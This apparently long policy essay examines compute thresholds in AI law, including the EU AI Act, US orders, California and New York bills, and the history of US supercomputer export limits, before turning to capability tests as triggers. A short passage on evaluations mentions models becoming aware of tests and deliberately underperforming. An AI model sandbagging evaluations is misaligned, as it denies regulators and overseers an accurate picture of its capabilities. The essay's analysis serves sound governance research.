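The gains may have sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs may explain some of this, but probably not all of it, since each further reduction in loss normally takes more compute than the last.

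A small developer may not get the full benefit, however, because many new methods help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. The gap should be much smaller between 10^26 and 10^25, so 15 months may be somewhat too short but is unlikely to be far off. Using the sixfold rate to predict what someone could do with a thousandth of the compute would be riskier.

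The AI Act came into force in August 2024. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, it would have improved about 65-fold by December 2026, and what took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 would now take about 1.5 × 10^23. That doesn't mean the EU's threshold is 65 times too high, because models trained on 10^25 FLOP in 2024 turned out to be less dangerous than some people had feared, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler therefore thought it unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. But regulators can adjust only once for the discovery that 2024's models were fairly safe, whereas efficiency gains accumulate every year, so the threshold will eventually have to come down.

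The same arithmetic weakens Sacks's objection. Matching a model trained on 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would have taken about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods of August 2024, so the model may be ordinary by current standards and still more capable than anything lawmakers had seen when they chose the threshold. Whether it needs regulating depends on whether the danger comes from its absolute capability or from its capability relative to other models. Some risks shrink once better models are widely available, because defenders can use them too, for example to fix the software flaws that a weaker model would find. But a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is still dangerous when better models exist.

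### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Until recently, outsiders mostly had to guess how much compute the leading American developers used. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, made the same point on social media and added that many of the models were trained with far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

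This weakens the case for thresholds of 10^26 operations, because a model can be among the best in the world and still not reach the line in California's law. It is a much weaker objection to the EU's threshold, since a model can use under 10^26 operations and still be well above 10^25. It also weakens Sacks's comparison, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models are less than ten times above the proposed US cutoff, not a hundred times.

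The disclosure doesn't state how much compute Anthropic's largest models took. "Most" allows exceptions, most likely Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, its strongest released models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points this out and guesses that an early version of Fable took about 3 × 10^26. The disclosure also covers only released models. Anthropic's charts show three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 notes that the November one scores well above the best Claude model on the market. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the November model took more or less than 10^26.

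Nesov's estimates for another group of models, Claude Opus 4, show how far off even an informed outsider can be without the developer's figures. Before the disclosure, Nesov assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the 6ND formula. Afterwards Nesov revised this to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The revision cut the estimate by a factor of about four, from above 10^26 to below it. If outsiders have overestimated other developers' models in the same way, published counts of models above each threshold are too high.

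The disclosure also makes spending a less reliable guide to the size of training runs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433m in the whole of 2023. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70m, a 10^26 run would cost less than 1% of that quarter's spending. Developers also need compute to serve users and to run experiments, and those experiments help them find the efficiency gains that keep training runs small. Epoch AI's projection of 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 extrapolates growing investment in the largest runs, so the actual number may be closer to its low scenario.

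The user backslashN, who started the LessWrong discussion, also saw a problem for several proposed international agreements under which governments would monitor large computing clusters. The proposals assume that nobody could build a dangerous model without such a cluster, but if frontier models need less than 10^26 operations, smaller, unmonitored clusters may be enough. Nesov replied that this depends on which capabilities are dangerous. Nesov guessed that the latest methods save about two thirds of the compute, so a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match the early version of Fable. With a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that barrier wouldn't last much more than a year.

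### Capability that the count leaves out

The same amount of compute produces more capability each year. Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold from time to time, but Epoch AI, in a 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, argued that this would probably not be enough, because developers now get capability from sources that a simple total of training operations leaves out or gives too little weight. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text) made up 90% to 99% of training compute, but other kinds of work have since become more important.

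After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason at length by letting it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. OpenAI's o1 probably started from the same base as its earlier model GPT-4o, with extra training that took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. o1 scored 77% on a test of PhD-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard competition mathematics, against 50%. Epoch AI thinks spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering.

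DeepSeek built R1-Zero, an experimental model, by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. Over 8,000 steps, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. This took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, bringing the estimated total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half of the EU threshold.

Both the EU and the 2023 US order counted training operations equally, but one operation used for reinforcement learning can add as much capability as many used for pretraining. Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates, show how large this difference can be. They include each model's pretraining loss (lower is better) and its score on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

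| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the best pretraining result in the table, but o1 and o3 are more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's worry that limits on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. A threshold that counted only pretraining would create the same incentive.

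In distillation, a small "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a large "teacher", which takes much less compute than learning everything from raw text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% of the compute. The total compute behind a student includes training the teacher and running it to produce the outputs, but Epoch AI says that regulators typically count only the student's own training. A developer could therefore train one very large model, keep it in-house, and release a series of students that each fall below the threshold. Companies already do this for commercial reasons, because small models are faster and cheaper to run. For example, Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

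**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Producing this text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, although Epoch AI considers that an extreme case. The US order left this compute out of its count. The EU includes it, but its wording leaves some hard cases unresolved. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained partly on practice environments that other models had generated, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to sort and improve existing data, and it isn't obvious how much of that work belongs in the total.

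In reinforcement learning, a separate reward model often judges the main model's answers. Training the reward model can mean generating and assessing millions of responses, and the quality of its judgements limits what the main model can learn. OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI says that regulators don't count the compute used to train reward models at all. That may be an overstatement for the EU, whose recital covers all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, though it doesn't mention reward models.

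A model can also do better without further training if it generates more reasoning, tries a problem many times, or has access to a web browser and a programming environment. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning performs about 2 × 10^15 operations. A thousand such attempts take 2 × 10^18 operations, or one five-millionth of the EU threshold, but a user who keeps the best attempt may get a solution to a problem that the model would fail on its first try. Anthropic's Claude Code makes an existing model much better at programming by giving it tools.

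Regulators could close some of these gaps by counting more compute, e.g. by adding the teacher's compute to the student's. But they would need to decide how to divide one teacher's compute among ten students, and how much weight to give to reinforcement learning. Researchers don't yet know how much each kind of compute contributes or how the kinds interact. Run-time reasoning is even harder to count, because the developer doesn't know before release how much compute users will use. A more complete count would also lose much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

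### Is a first filter good enough?

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. In one of Hooker's examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B (2023). By the 6ND formula, training the Llama model took about 7 × 10^23 operations, about a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24.

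Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood what the thresholds are for. They agree that compute is too crude to determine which safeguards a model needs. They think it should be used only to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that the developer's obligations should then depend on tests of the model's capabilities. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of doing a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level.

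Hooker has turned out to be more accurate than Heim and Koessler about the speed of change. In May 2024, Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. OpenAI released the first version of o1 that September. Epoch AI later found that the best models' scores on its capability index had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the compute and at most about 14% for the language models they knew of. The EU was right not to follow that advice, which a year later would have given GPT-4o and o1 the same count.

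Their main argument doesn't depend on that advice, and a long list of harmless models above the threshold doesn't refute the argument. A filter fails when it misses something that needed a closer look. By that standard, a threshold of 10^26 has already failed, since Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models below it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had earlier noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below 10^26, even though US government tests found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) than similar American models.

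The EU's lower threshold has done better, but it has also missed a capable model. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was close to o1 in mathematics and programming, yet its training probably took less than half of the threshold's 10^25 operations. R1 caused no disaster, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. But the AI Office has to notice the model first, and the threshold was supposed to identify such models.

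Despite Hooker's criticism, regulators have no better measure to use before training begins, because a developer's forecast of a model's capabilities is much harder to check than its order for chips. Epoch AI lists the ways the compute count goes wrong but still expects frontier capabilities to appear mostly where developers use the most compute. That seems right for the best models, and it supports using compute to decide which developers must notify a regulator and run tests. It is a much weaker argument for a high threshold, because a model a year behind the frontier can need far less compute and still be dangerous.

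If compute is to work as a first filter, the threshold should be low and the first duties light. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered DeepSeek-R1. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, cutting the threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of progress, and each cut brings in many more developers whose models are no cause for concern. It would be reasonable to ask these developers for a short notification and a standard set of tests. The full duties that the AI Act attaches to systemic-risk models would be hard to justify for most of them, and the AI Office would struggle to check their compliance.

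## How compute thresholds in law have been set and revised since the 1990s

Governments regulated computers by counting operations long before they applied the idea to AI. From the early 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export any computer above a certain speed, because other countries could use fast machines to design nuclear weapons, break codes and manage battlefields. The US government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. AI thresholds instead count the total operations in a training run, but in both cases officials had to choose a number that the technology soon exceeded.

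### The export limit for computers, 1994–2006

In 1992, the Commerce Department required a licence to export computers above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The US set this limit jointly with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers. By February 1994 the two countries had agreed to raise it to 1,500 MTOPS, although the US still wanted 2,000 (Federal Register, 1994).

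Two years later, the department's Bureau of Export Administration sorted countries into four tiers in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). Tier 1 allies could buy any computer without a licence, and Tier 2 countries such as South Korea and Poland could buy machines of up to 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 4 states, which the US accused of supporting terrorism, could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument concerned Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

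| In force | Licence-free limit for Tier 3 (MTOPS) | Time since last change | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 (before the tiers existed) | About 2 years | Agreement with Japan |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | 23 months | Such computers would be widely available within two years |
| August 1999 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military from January 2000 | 42 months | Computers up to 6,500 were too common to control |
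| March 2000 | 20,000 civilian; 12,500 military from August 2000 | 7 months | Continuing technical progress |
| October 2000 | 28,000 for both | 7 months | Computers up to 28,000 were widely available |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3 months | Buyers could link personal computers into fast clusters |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 14 months | Faster computers were widely available |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | 50 months | MTOPS no longer identified the computers that mattered |

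The Bureau had planned for the 1996 limits to work for 18 to 24 months and expected 7,000-MTOPS computers to be common by early 1998, but the limits lasted three and a half years. Meanwhile, Congress had become worried about where exported computers were going. Russia had reportedly evaded the licensing rules to get 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Chinese military institute had obtained a Sun Microsystems computer. In November 1997, Congress passed a law that slowed increases to the limits. It required the President to send Congress a report justifying each increase, and part of the increase could take effect only about 180 days after the report.

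The next increase came in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), which immediately raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS. But until January 2000, exporters still had to notify the Bureau before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and they needed a licence if another department objected within ten days. The Bureau had already concluded that it could not control computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS, yet exporters had to follow this procedure for them for almost six more months. Congress cut this waiting period to 60 days in October 2000.

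In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review the limits every six months, and at first it did. It announced an increase in February 2000, which the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) put into effect in March, and further increases in August 2000 and January 2001. The Bush administration added another in January 2002. By then the civilian limit had risen 27-fold in 31 months. If the 1996 limits had stayed in place, an American company would have needed a licence to sell many new desktop computers to a Chinese bank in 2004, because most ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

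Even frequent increases did not keep up with clusters, groups of ordinary computers that work together as one fast machine. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. The Commerce Department's own advisory committee had reported this in May 1999. So when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS in October 2000, a buyer could assemble a machine two and a half times as fast without a licence. But clusters were an imperfect substitute for a single fast computer. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building it, because without a vendor's software people had to schedule the work and move the data by hand.

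Only the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), which raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, gave clusters as a reason for an increase. A year later, a commercial product prompted the last increase. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a press report that a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would run at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit. The explanation in the Federal Register (2002) mentioned only the "widespread availability" of computers.

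### What the limit was meant to prevent

GAO criticised the increases mainly because nobody had said what the limit was for. According to *Export Controls* (1998), the government had relied in 1996 on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that fast computers were uncontrollable and did not examine how countries of concern might use them. In later testimony (*Export Controls*), GAO complained that the executive branch had still not said which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance.

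The 1997 law was supposed to fix this by requiring each presidential report to cover whether other countries could supply such computers, every significant military use of them, and how those uses would affect US security. Presidents sent six reports between 1999 and 2006, and GAO found all six inadequate, in reviews from *Export Controls* (1999) to *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). GAO's *Export Controls* (2001), for example, criticised the January 2001 report for covering only some of the military uses. All the increases still went ahead, because Congress had required a justification but had not made the increase depend on its quality.

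In 1996, the Bureau found that computers at and above 10,000 MTOPS had "a significant number of strategic applications". Less than five years later, military buyers in China and Russia could generally import computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS without a licence, unless they worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. By then, 10,000-MTOPS computers had become easier to buy, but nothing suggests that they had become less useful to weapons designers.

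The government's defence was reasonable, because a licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent machine elsewhere. But whether equivalent machines were available was partly a matter of judgement. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) warned that raising the threshold to 190,000 would give countries of concern computers they had struggled to build, and that the US could not monitor how buyers used many of the computers it exported.

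The limit was also raised but never lowered. In 1999, a congressional committee under Christopher Cox recommended lowering the limits for China if it refused to let American inspectors check how it used imported computers. In January 2002, a Commerce Department official testified that China had denied access to some advanced machines and that about 700 inspections were outstanding. That month, President Bush announced the increase to 190,000.

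### Replacing the unit

Changing the threshold proved much easier than replacing the metric, MTOPS. The Stanford study had concluded in November 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. By early 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, all wanted to abandon it. President Clinton said in January 2001 that there was no meaningful standard left and that the controls should end, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. Defenders of MTOPS argued that everyone knew how to use it and nobody had a clearly better alternative.

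The replacement came in 2006, within five months of the US and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, agreeing on a new formula. Wassenaar agreements could take longer to reach national law. The *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002), implemented one a year after members had made it.

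The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes two flaws in the earlier measure, MTOPS. The government was most concerned about vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and suit some kinds of military research, but MTOPS treated them much like clusters of cheap processors. It also counted short, simple operations that ordinary chips now performed for sound and video, which could make those chips look up to twice as capable at scientific work as they were.

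The new formula counts only high-precision floating-point operations and gives vector processors three times the weight of others:

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × vector speed + 0.3 × other speed

Speeds are in teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations per second. At one teraflop, a vector computer scores 0.9, above the limit of 0.75, while a cluster of ordinary processors scores 0.3 and needs no licence for most destinations. The Bureau acknowledged that the weights are rough averages.

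Officials had considered several alternatives since 1999, including counting processors and taking into account the speed of a computer's memory and internal connections. They rejected these because the terms were hard to define or the calculation needed more confidential data from manufacturers. AI regulators would face similar difficulties if they gave different weights to pretraining and reinforcement learning. The 2006 formula shows that a regulator can weight operations by how much they matter, but officials took more than ten years to get from the Stanford study to the new unit. By contrast, the January 2001 increase, which tripled the limit, took effect nine days after it was announced.

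### The numbers in AI law

Since 2023, at least six American and European measures have used a training-compute threshold.

| Measure | Threshold (operations) | Main reason for the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, October 2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | To learn about models larger than any then known | Revoked, January 2025 |
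| AI Act (EU, 2024) | 10^25 | To cover the most advanced models of 2023 | In force |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 10^26, and over $100m of compute | To cover only very large and expensive models | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion rule (US, January 2025) | 10^26, for models with unpublished weights | To keep the strongest models from rival states | Withdrawn before companies had to comply, May 2025 |
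| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | To cover frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | 10^26 | To cover frontier developers, in line with California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

President Biden's order was the first of these, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. It required developers to report on models that might, for example, help non-experts make biological weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks. Less than six weeks later, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold ten times lower. The American threshold was above every model publicly known at the time, so that officials would hear about the next generation. The EU wanted its threshold to include the best existing models, and the Commission said that 10^25 covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

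Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. This does not necessarily mean he had changed his mind about compute, because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and so imposes much lighter duties on the developers it covers. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500m.

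The Bureau of Industry and Security, which had managed the MTOPS limits, also wrote the AI Diffusion rule. The rule required a licence to export the weights of powerful closed models, but exempted those weaker than the best model whose weights anyone could download. Its scope would therefore have narrowed as open models improved, without officials having to revise a threshold. The exemption applied the availability argument of the 1990s automatically and had the same weakness, because the release of a dangerous open model would also have exempted closed models that were just as dangerous. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal two days before companies had to start complying, calling it burdensome and harmful to relations with other countries.

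Both state laws face pressure from Washington. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to request a draft federal law that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have overridden either law by early December 2026. In November, Sacks criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the figure in both state laws.

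### How the EU can correct its threshold

The AI Act gives the European Commission more ways to correct a bad threshold than any of the American measures provides. Some of these powers apply to a single model, and others change the general rule.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. For example, a company might use 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that translates well but does badly on tests of reasoning, programming and biology. The company could submit those results, and if the Commission accepted them, the extra duties would not apply. This process works for a few unusual models, but it would work less well if 100 to 300 models crossed the threshold by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning forecast, because the Commission would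 have to assess each argument separately and most of the models would no longer be exceptional.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, test results and number of users. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation so far.

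The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that does not need a full new law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, normally have three months to object and can extend this by another three. A new threshold could therefore apply within about six months of the Commission adopting it. The Commission can use the same power to add other benchmarks and indicators, so it is less tied to one unit than American officials were to MTOPS.

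Guidelines can be changed faster still, though they aren't binding. The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025 restate the 10^25 presumption and add two numbers that the Act doesn't contain. The first helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission had suggested 10^22 in its consultation that April, so it raised the figure tenfold in three months.

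The other new threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. A company takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25. This spares the many small companies that fine-tune a model for their own customers from those duties. But a modification can make a model far more capable while using less than a third of the original compute. The reinforcement learning that made DeepSeek's R1-Zero so much better at mathematics took only about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. If another company had done the same to a model it had downloaded, it would have fallen below the threshold.

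### The argument over raising 10^25

The EU's threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, and no amendment seems to have followed by early December. The Commission knew of the problem by February 2026, when LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one, even though tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. Legislators could also have changed the threshold while they were amending the Act in 2026. The Parliament adopted its version of the changes on 16 June, as recorded in the Council of the European Union's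 *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), but Article 51 still gave 10^25 six weeks later.

Industry groups have asked for 10^26. That would match the American state laws and spare many developers whose models are well behind the best.

The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree that the present threshold covers too many models, but did not endorse a replacement. In their July 2025 statement, they argue from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which ties it to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, a model can stop posing systemic risk just because better ones appear, and any fixed threshold will become too low as the leading models improve. The chairs had repeatedly told the AI Office that they were writing for 5 to 15 companies. If the law now applies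 to many more, smaller developers will have to follow procedures designed for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The chairs suggested four remedies: raising the threshold, giving developers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption it creates, exploring triggers based on capability, and announcing that enforcement will focus on risks specific to the frontier. The last is the easiest because the Commission needs no new legislation for it. But developers well behind the frontier would still be legally bound by duties that the Commission had said it would not enforce, and a later Commission could decide to enforce them. A quick way to contest the presumption is better for developers that want certainty, but it would mean more work for the AI Office.

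Raising the threshold to 10^26 looks much riskier now that Anthropic has disclosed that it advanced the frontier with models below that level. The Act would no longer presume that those models pose systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate them one by one, using a power it does not seem to have used yet. The industry proposal would thus exclude some of the models that the chairs wanted the law to focus on. The chairs' complaint about scope is still sound, but a tenfold increase is the wrong response. It would be safer to keep 10^25 and use a simplified procedure to exempt developers whose models are clearly behind the frontier.

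The EU has to choose what its threshold is for, a choice American officials avoided in the 1990s. If the Act is meant to cover the most capable models at any given time, the threshold should rise with the market. If it is meant to prevent particular harms, the spread of similar models is not a reason to raise the threshold, because it does not make those models safe. The chairs' reading has good support in the text of the Act, but it risks repeating the problem with the export limits, which kept rising past the level at which the government had found military uses.

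### How often regulators updated a threshold in time

A fair test of an increase is whether the new number took effect before the old one had started to cover ordinary technology. American export officials met that test with perhaps two of their five increases between 1999 and 2002. The August 1999 increase came about a year and a half after the Bureau had expected 7,000-MTOPS computers to be common. Both increases in 2000 left the limit well below the speed of clusters that the government already knew about. The increase to 85,000 MTOPS raised the limit above those clusters, and the increase to 190,000 came as the new Itanium servers reached the market. The limit for Tier 3 then stayed the same for four years.

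An exporter would see the record this way. GAO might have said that every increase came too early, because no president had adequately assessed how foreign armed forces would use the faster machines.

No AI regulator has yet used a power to update a statutory compute threshold to change one, though some had little chance to. Biden's order allowed the Commerce Department to replace the 10^26 figure. In September 2024 the department proposed reporting rules that kept it, which was reasonable when almost no known model had reached that level. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the definition of a covered model from 2027. The EU has been able to change its threshold since August 2024 but has not done so in 28 months, while the number of models above it has grown.

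The Clinton administration's record differs from the EU's partly because American computer makers were losing sales and pressed for each increase. Another reason is that the administration had publicly promised a review every six months, whereas the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" and sets no date. The Commission also had no one responsible for noticing when an amendment was necessary. The chairs wrote in July 2025 that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the office, and recommended a special unit to do so.

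Business pressure is an unreliable substitute for a review date because it mainly pushes thresholds up. Companies rarely ask a government to regulate more of their products, and US officials never lowered the MTOPS limit for Tier 3 as a whole. If algorithms keep improving, AI thresholds will eventually need to fall, and the export controls offer no example of a regulator doing this. California has scheduled reviews by requiring its Department of Technology to report every year, from January 2027, on whether the definitions in SB 53 still fit. But the department can only make recommendations, and the legislature must pass a new law to change the compute threshold.

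## Triggers other than training compute

Training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do, and reviewing the threshold on time would not change that. Lawmakers could instead base the trigger on a model's tested abilities, how well it predicts text, how it compares with other models, or the company that built it.

### Capability tests

A capability trigger covers a model if it can do something dangerous, which is closer than compute to what lawmakers care about. Developers already name dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test for this capability, in which researchers ask novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the groups' success rates.

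Such a test comes too late for duties that should apply during training, and its result depends on how much effort the tester puts in. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, varied the number of tokens that models could use on each task. It reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models in the study, the horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

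If a law covered every model with a cyber time horizon above eight hours, the same model would fall outside the law when tested with the smaller token allowance and well inside it with the larger one. Lawmakers would therefore have to fix the allowance as well, and that number would go out of date too. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, and as tokens get cheaper, attackers can afford to use more. It also estimates that an AI agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. A test capped at 50 million tokens can't show whether a model could do a week's work.

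AISI's answer is to look for the token allowance beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. A law could copy this by requiring developers to test until the results level off. This would be cheap for health questions, because every model levelled off within its usual allowance. It could be very expensive for programming and hacking, where an agent can check its work and try again. On one programming benchmark, a recent model used up to a billion tokens.

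Tests can also become too easy. When MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, came out in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023 and that developers have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. A 2020 law covering models that scored above 80% would have applied to GPT-4, and later to almost every decent model. Raising the threshold would have helped little, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

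METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tried to keep ahead of this by adding longer and more open-ended tasks, but its researchers still find measurement increasingly difficult, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, and the length of the tasks that the best models can complete has been doubling every four months. At that rate, if the best models can complete 16-hour tasks now, the best models a year later will complete 128-hour ones. To measure those models, METR would have to pay skilled people to work full-time on a single task for more than three weeks.

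Some of the new tasks have no answer that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff graded the designs and found none of them useful. This is a sensible way to test research judgement, but a legal trigger based on it would depend on the graders' opinions, so it would work like an open-textured standard even if it were expressed as a number.

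Deliberate underperformance on tests may also become a bigger problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects models to become even more aware of when they are being tested. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, concluded in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role policymakers expect them to play.

A composite index would stay useful longer than a single test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can add harder tests as old ones become too easy. But an index averages over skills, so a model that is very good at hacking and ordinary at everything else would get an ordinary score. It also matters who calculates the index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method using hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly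 comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of outside notes on the institute.

### Limits on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how little probability a model gives, on average, to the correct next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki uses the equivalent term "log-perplexity". Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

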